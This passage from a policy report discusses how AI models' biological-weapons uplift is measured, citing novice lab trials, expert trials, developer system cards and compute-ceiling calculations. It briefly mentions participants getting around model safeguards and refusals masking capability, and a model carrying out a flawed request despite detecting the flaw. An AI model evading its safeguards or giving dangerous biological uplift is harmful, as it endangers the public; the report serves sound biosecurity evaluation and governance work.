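Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) take the opposing view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that tacit knowledge is a much lower barrier than people assume. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped to create the VCT. They distinguish routine skills, which people can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement about new kinds of failure, which takes years to develop. They think misuse may need only the routine skills. As evidence that people can acquire these, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual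 genetic-engineering competition.

Most of those students had teachers, so the numbers are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. The Active Site trial is better evidence for Jia and colleagues' point. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive over several generations with no teacher and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. So a lack of basic manual skill can't be the main obstacle for every task, though success rates below 20% on the other two core tasks still need an explanation.

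A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, a US research organisation, offers an explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any work by hand. Participants could make this choice at a computer, so it ought to be where a model helps most.

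Fewer people in the AI group failed at the lab work than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 60 of the group's 77 people requested materials and 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 had apparently failed at the lab work. The notebooks show that many participants had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right materials but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and the 12 who did are 41% of them, compared with 21% of the original 56.

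Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice accounts for part of the disappointing result. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions much better. A new trial could well find more uplift, so the 2025 trial offers less reassurance about current models.

But the 41% probably overestimates what everyone could have achieved with good advice. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed there anyway.

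Even if the 41% applied to everyone, the effect on the whole sequence would be moderate. If all 60 people had started with the right materials and method, about 25 would have completed the DNA task. Of the 12 who actually completed it, four went on to finish all three core tasks. At that rate, about eight of the 25 would finish all three, or 11% of the AI group. That is about four percentage points above the internet group's 6.6%, short of a ten-point threshold. The true figure for a 2026 model could be higher, because better advice would presumably help with the other tasks too. It could also be lower, because no novice has acted on the newer models' answers in this reanalysis. Uplift requires correct advice, but the participant also has to understand it, trust it and carry it out.

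Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further than the reanalysis, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They based this on examples, and the Active Site trial, which used models from the same year, suggests they were too confident about novices. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still considers limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill significant barriers for non-experts and calls the laboratory evidence mixed.

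A wet-lab trial with 2026 models is the obvious way to settle the matter, but Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work in November 2026. The published results from Active Site and Los Alamos both used models released in 2025 or earlier. METR explains the lag by noting that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, during which developers launched four new frontier models. METR proposes a new trial every six months, with cheaper tests in between, but says this works only for decisions that a developer can reverse, such as how strictly to protect a model that stays on the developer's servers. A government can't use a trial to correct a ceiling that was too high if somebody has already published the dangerous model.

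### Spotting a weak novice test

Anyone reviewing a ceiling will receive test results from developers who want to train larger models and from critics who want to stop them. Low statistical power, participants' poor use of AI and the model's refusals tend to hide uplift, so these problems matter most when a developer reports that its model does not help novices.

Low statistical power is the easiest problem to check. When success is as rare as it was in the Active Site trial, a standard calculation shows that researchers need about 160 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point rise. The trial had half that number because Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They could still exclude a ten-point rise, but three more successes in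 the AI group would have brought it back within the interval. A reviewer should ask for the interval around a result and compare it with the criterion's threshold, because "no significant difference" on its own could mean either that the model is harmless or that the trial was too small.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer detailed records of how participants use a model and where they go wrong. Such records are valuable, as the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis shows, but a government deciding whether to prohibit a training run needs a yes-or-no answer.

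Participants' effort also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues' written-task participants were mostly staff on hourly pay with no reward for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist. Active Site paid a bonus for completing the protocol but barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions, which a determined attacker would do. Low motivation can depress both groups' scores, and it probably hides most of the benefit of a model that is more useful when questioned patiently.

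A reviewer can check whether participants used the model well by comparing their scores with the model's score when it works alone. If the model does better alone, as it often did in Zhang and colleagues' study, the trial has measured the participants' limits as well as the model's. The best users' results are worth examining separately, because a population of millions will contain many people who are better at using AI than the average student after four hours of training.

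Refusals can make a capable model look harmless, as they probably did for Beam. A novice criterion should therefore require developers to test a version without refusals or filters. Safeguards sometimes have little effect. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. But this may not hold for every model, and a developer could strengthen the refusals just before a test.

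Without an end-to-end measure, a model usually looks more dangerous than it is. Tests based on questions or written plans leave out laboratory work, where many novices fail. Even the Active Site trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks, so completing its core tasks is easier than completing a real project. A trial can also understate the danger if it leaves out the stages where a model would help most, such as organising the whole project. A reviewer should ask which stages a trial covered and whether the same person had to complete all of them.

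## Testing whether a model helps skilled people and state teams

Novice trials use a simple measure, the share of people who finish the task. It suits novices because they start from roughly the same point and most fail without help. Trained people vary much more. A biologist two years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years of virology are both experts, but one may take a month over a job the other does in a week.

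Experts are also hard to recruit. Active Site found 153 novices around one city, while Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists have had six to twelve people per group.

Many experts succeed without help, so researchers may have to measure how much time a model saves them or how good a new design is. Neither measure has an obvious threshold. Halving the time a state laboratory needs for a job it already knows how to do adds little danger. The same saving could matter a great deal to someone working alone, because most people give up before they finish. On Righetti's estimates, a model that cut a year's work to six months would double the share of people who last long enough to finish.

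### Comparing experts with themselves

A crossover trial accounts for differences between experts by comparing each expert with themselves. Everyone does one task with only the internet and a different task of similar difficulty with both the internet and an AI model. Half use the model first, so that practice and tiredness don't favour either condition. Each task appears equally often with and without the model, in case one is harder than the other.

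The times below are invented.

| Expert | Internet only | With the model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent PhD A | 40 hours | 28 hours | 30% |
| Recent PhD B | 60 hours | 45 hours | 25% |
| Professor C | 10 hours | 8 hours | 20% |
| Professor D | 20 hours | 13 hours | 35% |

Without help, B takes six times as long as C, but the model saves each person between 20% and 35% of their time, with an average of 27.5%. Suppose a conventional trial had randomly assigned A and B to work with the model and the two professors to work without it. The averages would have been 36.5 hours with the model and 15 hours without. The model would have appeared to more than double the time, although it makes all four people faster.

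A conventional trial can avoid such accidents by recruiting enough people, but a crossover trial needs far fewer:

participants in a crossover trial = participants in a conventional trial × (1 − r) ÷ 2

Here r is the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks. If r is 0.8, a crossover trial needs about a tenth as many people as a conventional one. Researchers would then need about 15 experts instead of roughly 130 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

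People can't unlearn what a model has taught them, so someone who uses the model on the first task may also do better on the second task without the model, and the measured benefit will then be too small. The design also works better for routine work than for original research, since two unsolved problems are rarely equally hard.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for a few of their novices, but the expert trials that OpenAI and Anthropic have published either compare separate groups or have no comparison group.

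### GPT-4 with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a planning trial with 50 experts and 50 students. The experts had biology doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, and outside specialists scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

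| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Average gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version without refusals | Public version |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Even before such a correction, a trial with 25 people in each half can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The model did not make either group faster.

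Accuracy seems to have improved more than three times as much for experts as for students, but the comparison is unfair because the two groups used different versions of the model. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent some time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and about half of them used chatbots every day, which very few of the experts did. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it, so the model narrowed the gap on those tasks.

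### PhD biologists with newer models

Anthropic has tested much more capable models with trained people. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document it published on the new model's abilities and risks, reports a planning trial with PhD biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

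| Condition | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. But participants with Opus 4.6 made one more critical error on average than those with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and the two groups contained different people. If such differences can produce a gap of one critical error, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview may also be partly luck.

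The result also depends on the scoring criterion. Even the best protocols had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written, and a criterion that counted only successes would have found no uplift. But a skilled biologist would probably correct some of the errors at the bench, which makes a protocol with two mistakes more useful to them than to a novice. The trial included no laboratory work, so it can't show how many errors they would correct.

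The biologists seem to have added little to the model's own work. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures when it worked alone with extra software tools, slightly fewer than the average for biologists who used it. A novice might therefore have done as well by copying the model's protocol. If trained people benefit more than novices, the difference is likely to appear in the laboratory, where they have to recognise what has gone wrong.

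Anthropic counts this trial as evidence about known weapons, although its threshold for known weapons concerns people with only a basic technical background. The participants more closely resemble trained people who want a known agent, a group that company thresholds leave out.

To test whether Mythos Preview helps with novel weapons, Anthropic gave ten PhD biologists the model and 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. A separate panel of more than a dozen specialists produced largely feasible scenarios with the model's help. Anthropic assumes such people could have found credible scenarios without the model, so it relied on their ratings of how much the model had helped. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the score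 for help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

### Why Mythos 5 can help state teams and still be below the threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic released the most capable model it had trained, in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public with safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners, with some safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but does not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic calls this judgement much less clear than it was for earlier models.

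The two statements are compatible because CB-2 is now about replacing experts. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of the few world-leading specialists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team has a 20% chance of developing a novel weapon with such a specialist and a 2% chance without one. A model that raises these chances to 30% and 5% helps the team considerably in both cases, but it does not replace the specialist, because 5% is still far below 20%.

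Anthropic's April wording required a model to "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic admitted that many models already did so on a very literal reading, simply by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the text. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification. This is partly fair, because the April tests already compared the model with world-leading experts. But the help Anthropic now attributes to Mythos 5 might well have met the April wording, if the weapons in question could do damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which the wording also required.

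A negotiator's choice between the two wordings could decide whether a model like Mythos 5 may be trained. Based on Anthropic's own assessment, a rule against substantially helping trained people or state teams would probably exclude the model, but a rule only against replacing top specialists would not.

The best evidence that Mythos 5 might replace specialists comes from a defensive exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams scored higher than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that similar work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

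Anthropic infers that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, but there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. The time saved is also the graders' estimate for the same reason.

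Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. It reports that this time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The two exercises suggest that the gap between generalists and specialists is small when both have the model, at least for written plans on this subject.

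Anthropic's reasons for keeping both models below CB-2 mostly concern judgement and originality. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It sometimes carried out a flawed request after detecting the flaw, and its plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them. Mythos 5.1 had the same weaknesses. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that either model could run a research programme, but they matter less if the user is a capable scientist who supplies the judgement.

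The evidence on novel weapons also depends on very few people. Three chemistry experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1. Two gave it 3 on the same scale, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but objects that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts and reported no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk.

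Automated tests have larger comparison groups. In one, Anthropic compares models with 57 skilled people at predicting the properties of harmless RNA sequences and designing new ones. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of these people on prediction. The review estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may understate the model's ability. But the test measures what a model does alone, and a model can outperform most specialists on a narrow task without adding much to a team that already includes such specialists.

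### No expert laboratory trial and no state team

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial that compares trained biologists or chemists working with and without an AI model. Such a trial would need much harder tasks than those in a pilot Anthropic ran in 2024. Eight participants carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, but both groups did well on every task, so there was little for the model to improve.

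There is no public test with a state-level team either. The closest is an exercise in which five teams of three worked on catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. All five had the model, so there were no unaided teams to compare them with.

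Anthropic also compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reports that those with the model did significantly better. It calls both the chemists and the teams of three non-experts, apparently because they had no weapons background. Anyone reviewing a ceiling should check such labels, because a chemist with a doctorate is a skilled lone actor by this report's definition and would be excluded from any novice trial.

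A state programme would have many more people, its own laboratories and years instead of days. It is hard to say whether a model would help such a programme more or less than it would help a team of three. The programme may already employ the specialists that a model would stand in for, but secrecy may keep them from talking to one another. Governments could test this with their own biodefence laboratories, but they would probably keep the results secret, and a rival government would have little reason to trust those results. A test in which a civilian institute worked for several months on a harmless research problem would be less realistic, but other governments could check it.

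These tests should use models without safeguards, because a state may be able to obtain one. Anthropic believes that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's full biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

### Whether a novice test warns too late

As models improve, trained people may get substantial help before novices do, because they know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. By the time a novice can complete a sequence of laboratory tasks with a model, trained people may have been using weaker models to solve their own problems for years. A ceiling set just below the level at which novices succeed would permit those weaker models. For known agents, a ceiling based on expert uplift would then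 have to be lower than one based on novice uplift, which is the opposite of the usual assumption.

The history of attacks and the reports on recent models both give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists with postgraduate training, and the suspect in the anthrax letters was a specialist. Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. The Active Site trial fits this pattern, since many of its novices acted on bad advice.

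However, several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought the model helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. The crop exercises also suggest this, because generalists nearly caught up with specialists. These observations are about who gains most from a given model, whereas the argument about late warning is about who first gains enough to matter. A specialist might benefit slightly from a weak model, even if a novice would benefit enormously from a strong one.

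Novices may well account for most of the added harm, because there are far more of them than experts, but a novice test could still give too little warning. On Righetti's point estimates, a model that helped only PhDs would add about 2,900 expected deaths a year.

Another reply is that experts need the help less. This is convincing for specialists working in their own field, but much less so for biologists trained in another, who could easily be the first to gain. The general microbiologists in Anthropic's exercises resemble these biologists more than a novice or an anthrax specialist does.

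A more serious difficulty is that testing with experts might trigger a warning too early, because nearly every useful scientific model saves experts some time. The argument about late warnings therefore justifies testing experts only if the criterion also defines how much help is too much.

### An experiment that could settle it

To decide between these positions, researchers would have to give people with different levels of training the same harmless laboratory tasks, with and without each of several models that differ widely in training compute. The results might look like this invented example, which shows how many percentage points each model adds to the share of people who succeed.

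| Participants | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Biologists from other fields | 4 | 11 | 18 |
| Specialists in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With a ten-point threshold, the middle model would substantially help biologists from other fields, but only the strongest would substantially help novices. Specialists would never reach the threshold, because nearly all of them succeed without help. The novice test would therefore lag behind the risk from trained biologists by the difference in training compute between the middle and strongest models. A modest safety margin on the novice criterion would cover a small difference, but if the difference were a hundredfold, a government could not protect against trained biologists by testing novices.

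Novices and biologists from other fields might instead both reach ten points with the same model, perhaps because a model that can fix one hard step can also explain the easy ones. The novice test would then be early enough, and the larger number of novices would be a good reason to prefer it.

A trial that measured only success would need hundreds of biologists in each arm, too many to be practical. A crossover trial that measured time and completed stages would need far fewer, but researchers would then have to estimate how much a given time saving raises the chance of finishing. They could start with older open models whose training compute is public, rather than wait for a new frontier model to find out which group gains first.

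## Converting each criterion into a compute figure

To turn verdicts on particular models into a ceiling, a negotiator needs a list of tested models, with the training compute, release date and verdict for each.

### The procedure

A model meets a criterion if it gives the prohibited help, and falls short if it does not. For each criterion, whoever sets the ceiling would:

1. decide what evidence counts, such as a test score, a developer's verdict or a laboratory trial;
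2. list the models with such evidence, and restate the compute of older ones in terms of today's methods;
3. find the smallest compute of any model that meets the criterion and the largest of any model that falls short;
4. divide the smallest compute that meets the criterion by a safety margin.

Suppose models trained with 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP don't meet the criterion, but models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP do. The dangerous ability then begins somewhere between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A margin of ten puts the ceiling at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would ban new models trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP even though the one tested didn't meet the criterion. If this seems too strict, researchers could test a model trained with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that model didn't meet the criterion either, a government could defend a smaller margin.

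The restatement in step 2 assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, although MIRI notes that the fall appears to be much faster in more recent data. At the threefold rate, a developer in November 2026 could match a model from mid-2025 with about a quarter of its compute.

The examples below use a tenfold margin. A factor of three covers one more year of progress, and a factor of about two covers the usual error in compute estimates. The rest is a small allowance for people getting better at using models.

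### When the evidence is incomplete

Developers often say only that they cannot rule out substantial help from a model. This leaves open whether the model meets the criterion, so the negotiator should calculate the ceiling twice, once counting the model as meeting it and once not. The difference between the two results is how much caution lowers the ceiling. If the difference is small, the burden of proof hardly matters, but if it is large, governments have to decide who bears that burden before they can agree on a number.

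A developer's doubt is also weaker evidence for a ban than for safeguards. OpenAI can treat a model as High and still sell it, so it loses fairly little by declaring that level. It might judge the same evidence differently if it then had to delete the model.

Unpublished compute is a more common problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates it from the number of chips and the training time where it can, and otherwise from test scores. To use test scores, it fits a curve for each test relating score to compute in models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It takes the median across tests as its estimate.

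When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For one DeepSeek model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these models score higher than their training compute would suggest. The method is also partly circular here, because a compute estimate based on a model's test scores isn't independent evidence of how much compute that level of ability takes.

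When a model's compute is uncertain, a negotiator should use the lower end of the range, because an overestimate makes the ceiling too high. An international agreement could do better by requiring developers to give inspectors the real figures.

Sometimes the bounds overlap because a model that falls short of the criterion took more compute to train than one that meets it. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate, and students who used it in OpenAI's planning trial gained little. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about a quarter as much and outscores experts on a test about human pathogens. Most of the overlap comes from the models' different release dates. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and if the compute needed to match a model falls threefold each year, a developer could match GPT-4 in November 2026 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, well below what gpt-oss-120b took. The two verdicts also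 come from different kinds of evidence, a trial with students and a test of the model itself, so step 1 has to come first.

If the bounds still overlap after both corrections, one developer probably has better methods or data than another. The ceiling should then be based on the smallest model that meets the criterion, because it has to hold for the most efficient developer.

### The compute estimates

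Epoch's list of large models stops in mid-2025, and developers of leading models have mostly kept their compute secret since. Compute can be calculated for one newer model, Reflection AI's Beam. The company reports that Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token (piece of text) and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

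We have only an upper limit for GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI (2025) analysed why it used less than GPT-4.5, which Epoch lists at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch, from chips and training time |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | MIRI |
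| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Epoch, from cost; range 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch, "speculative"; probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch, by comparison with GPT-4.5 |
| Beam | November 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from Reflection's figures; pre-training only |

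### A novice ceiling under three readings of the evidence

Benchmark scores give the lowest ceiling, because all 13 open models in Reflection's comparison outscored experts on questions about human pathogens. Among the models whose training compute is known, gpt-oss-120b is the most informative. Its training used 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP now. Dividing by ten as a safety margin gives a ceiling of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

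Even that could be too high, because none of the 13 models fell short and a much smaller one might also outscore the experts. Testing newer frontier models wouldn't help to find the threshold. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they exceeded every expert score on its question-based tests. Researchers would have to test older and smaller models until they found some that failed. SecureBio's public dashboard would help, because it covers more than three years of models from nine companies and combines their results into a single index of biological capability.

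A ceiling near 10^23 FLOP would be very restrictive. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts over 200 models above that level, up from two in 2017, and calls a threshold so far below the frontier unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models have not yet posed extreme risks. By the earlier arithmetic, 16 H100 chips would reach 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in about three months.

Developers' precautionary findings give a ceiling roughly ten times higher. Anthropic could not rule out the novice level for Claude Opus 4, though it had ruled it out for all its earlier models, and OpenAI took a similar position on GPT-5. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 was trained with less than 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.6 × 10^25 in today's terms. The ceiling would be a tenth of that, about 1.6 × 10^24. Using Epoch's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 instead would give nearly 4 × 10^24.

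Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 5 × 10^24 in today's terms, is on the other side of the line, and so is gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI examined gpt-oss-120b unusually thoroughly because an open model cannot be withdrawn after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI maximised the model's biological ability before testing it again. Across four external tests, it did about as well as o3 and better than an updated DeepSeek-R1. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) nevertheless concludes that it did not reach High. The model therefore meets the novice criterion on its test scores, but not in OpenAI's judgement.

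Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means that the model adds no material risk compared with similar open models. This rating doesn't help to set the compute ceiling, because if those models already help novices substantially, Beam could do so too and still be rated "Limited".

The criterion of completed laboratory work gives no ceiling, because no published trial has shown a model substantially raising the share of novices who finish a whole sequence of tasks. The Active Site trial used the leading models of summer 2025, probably including Claude Opus 4. On Epoch's central estimate, models equivalent to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP today therefore do not meet the criterion. At the lower end of Epoch's range, the figure is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

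Trials like this are hard to convert into a compute figure because participants could choose between several models. In the written-task study by Zhang and colleagues, novices had o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, so their large improvement can't be assigned to any one amount of training compute. A trial meant to inform a ceiling should give each group a single model whose training compute is known.

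### Expert ceilings for novel and known agents

For experts and state teams seeking a novel agent, developers' findings give only a lower bound, because no developer has declared that a model has reached this level. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 had not, which puts the threshold above roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP in today's terms. It concluded the same about Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 but has not published their compute, so they raise the bound by an unknown amount.

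Using Grok 4 instead would raise the bound to about 1.3 × 10^26, but this is weaker evidence because it rests on the absence of a declaration rather than on a test result. Grok 4 may also be less capable than its compute suggests. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any other model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A developer with better methods could therefore build a more capable model with the same compute.

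A government that wants an expert ceiling anyway could take the largest training compute figure among models that fall short of the expert criterion and divide it by ten. With Claude Opus 4 this gives about 4 × 10^24, which should keep next year's models within the range that developers have already examined. Such a ceiling would be a precaution against going beyond that range, and it would not show that models above it help anyone to make a novel agent.

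The evidence on experts and known agents is thin but points to a lower figure. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat, three months before the company first treated a model as High for novices. Nobody has a good estimate of o3's compute, but gpt-oss-120b matched o3 on the four biology tests and can serve as a rough stand-in. That puts the smallest model that meets the criterion at 1.3 × 10^24 in today's terms, and the ceiling at 1.3 × 10^23.

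### The implied ceilings side by side

The figures in this table illustrate the procedure and are not recommendations. All are in FLOP, restated for the methods of November 2026, and any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

| Attacker and agent | Evidence that counts | Largest model that falls short | Smallest model that meets the criterion | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
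| Novice, known | Benchmark scores | None found | 1.3 × 10^24 (gpt-oss-120b) | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Novice, known | Developers' precautionary findings | 5 × 10^24 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 1.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Novice, known | Completed laboratory work | 4 × 10^25 (Claude Opus 4) | None | None yet |
| Expert, known | Developers' findings | None found | 1.3 × 10^24 (gpt-oss-120b in place of o3) | 1.3 × 10^23 |
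| Expert or state, novel | Benchmark scores | None found | 3.3 × 10^24 (Beam) | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Expert or state, novel | Developers' findings | 4 × 10^25 (Claude Opus 4) | None | None yet |

The benchmark row for novel agents uses World-Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about research problems that require rare expert knowledge. Reflection reports that Beam answered 37.9% correctly, while biologists with doctorates averaged below 14%. The questions are not about weapons, and answering them is much easier than running a research programme. But they are a proxy for original research in the same way that the pathogen questions are a proxy for a novice's laboratory work, so a negotiator who accepts one can't easily dismiss the other.

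The precautionary ceiling for novices is close to MIRI's 10^24. This is a coincidence, since MIRI did not base its figure on what novices can do.

### Testing the claim that novice criteria imply much lower ceilings

People who make this claim usually compare a novice who wants a known agent with an expert who wants a novel one. Developers' findings support them on that comparison. GPT-5 meets the novice criterion at no more than 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in today's terms, while Claude Opus 4 falls short of the expert criterion at around 4 × 10^25. The explanation is also plausible. A known agent requires existing knowledge, which models acquire from their training text, while a novel one requires research ideas and judgement, which Anthropic's reviewers found lacking in Mythos 5.

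However, these figures show a gap of only two or three times, which is smaller than the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 alone. The real gap is probably wider because Mythos 5 also falls short, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much. The table gives a gap of a hundredfold or more only if the novice ceiling comes from benchmark scores and the expert bound from developers' judgements. If both come from benchmark scores, the ceilings are 1.3 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^23, which is no real difference. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from requiring stronger evidence that models help experts than that they help novices.

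The order can reverse when novices and experts are compared on the same agent. In the table, the expert ceiling for a known agent is about a twelfth of the novice ceiling based on developers' findings. A weaker model may be enough to help a trained biologist who lacks only one step.

The twelvefold figure is fragile because OpenAI said only that o3 "can help" experts, a lower standard than the meaningful help that defines High. If the expert criterion also required a large amount of help, the expert ceiling would rise and might exceed the novice one. The case for a reversal is strongest for biologists from neighbouring fields, and it depends more on the reasoning about missing steps than on the compute figures.

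If only completed laboratory work counts, neither criterion yields a ceiling, so the claim loses its support. Claude Opus 4 is then the largest model known to fall short for novices with known agents, and it also marks the lower bound for experts with novel agents. The novice threshold could even be the higher of the two, because guiding an untrained person through months of bench work may require a model that can follow what they are doing and notice their mistakes, whereas a state's scientists can do the work themselves and may need only good ideas.

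### What counting acceleration would change

The expert row for novel agents has no ceiling, but it would have one if speeding up a state programme counted as substantial help. Most of Anthropic's specialist panel thought that Mythos Preview saved experts meaningful time, so at least one model would already have met the criterion. The ceiling would then be at or below whatever training compute Mythos Preview took.

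It could be far below, depending on how large a saving counts. A negotiator could set the minimum saving in years cut from a programme.

The time saved at one stage can overstate the time saved across a whole weapons programme. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that experts can use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to try out far more designs. Suppose a programme needs two years for design and eight for laboratory work and testing. If agents made design ten times as fast, the programme would take 8.2 years instead of ten. If AI models also halved the other eight years, it would take 4.2. GovAI expects that laboratory work may eventually be automated too, which would remove much of this limit on the overall saving. Until then, a criterion based on the speed of the design stage would set the ceiling too low, so it should measure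 the time to a finished result.

### Where the conversion breaks down

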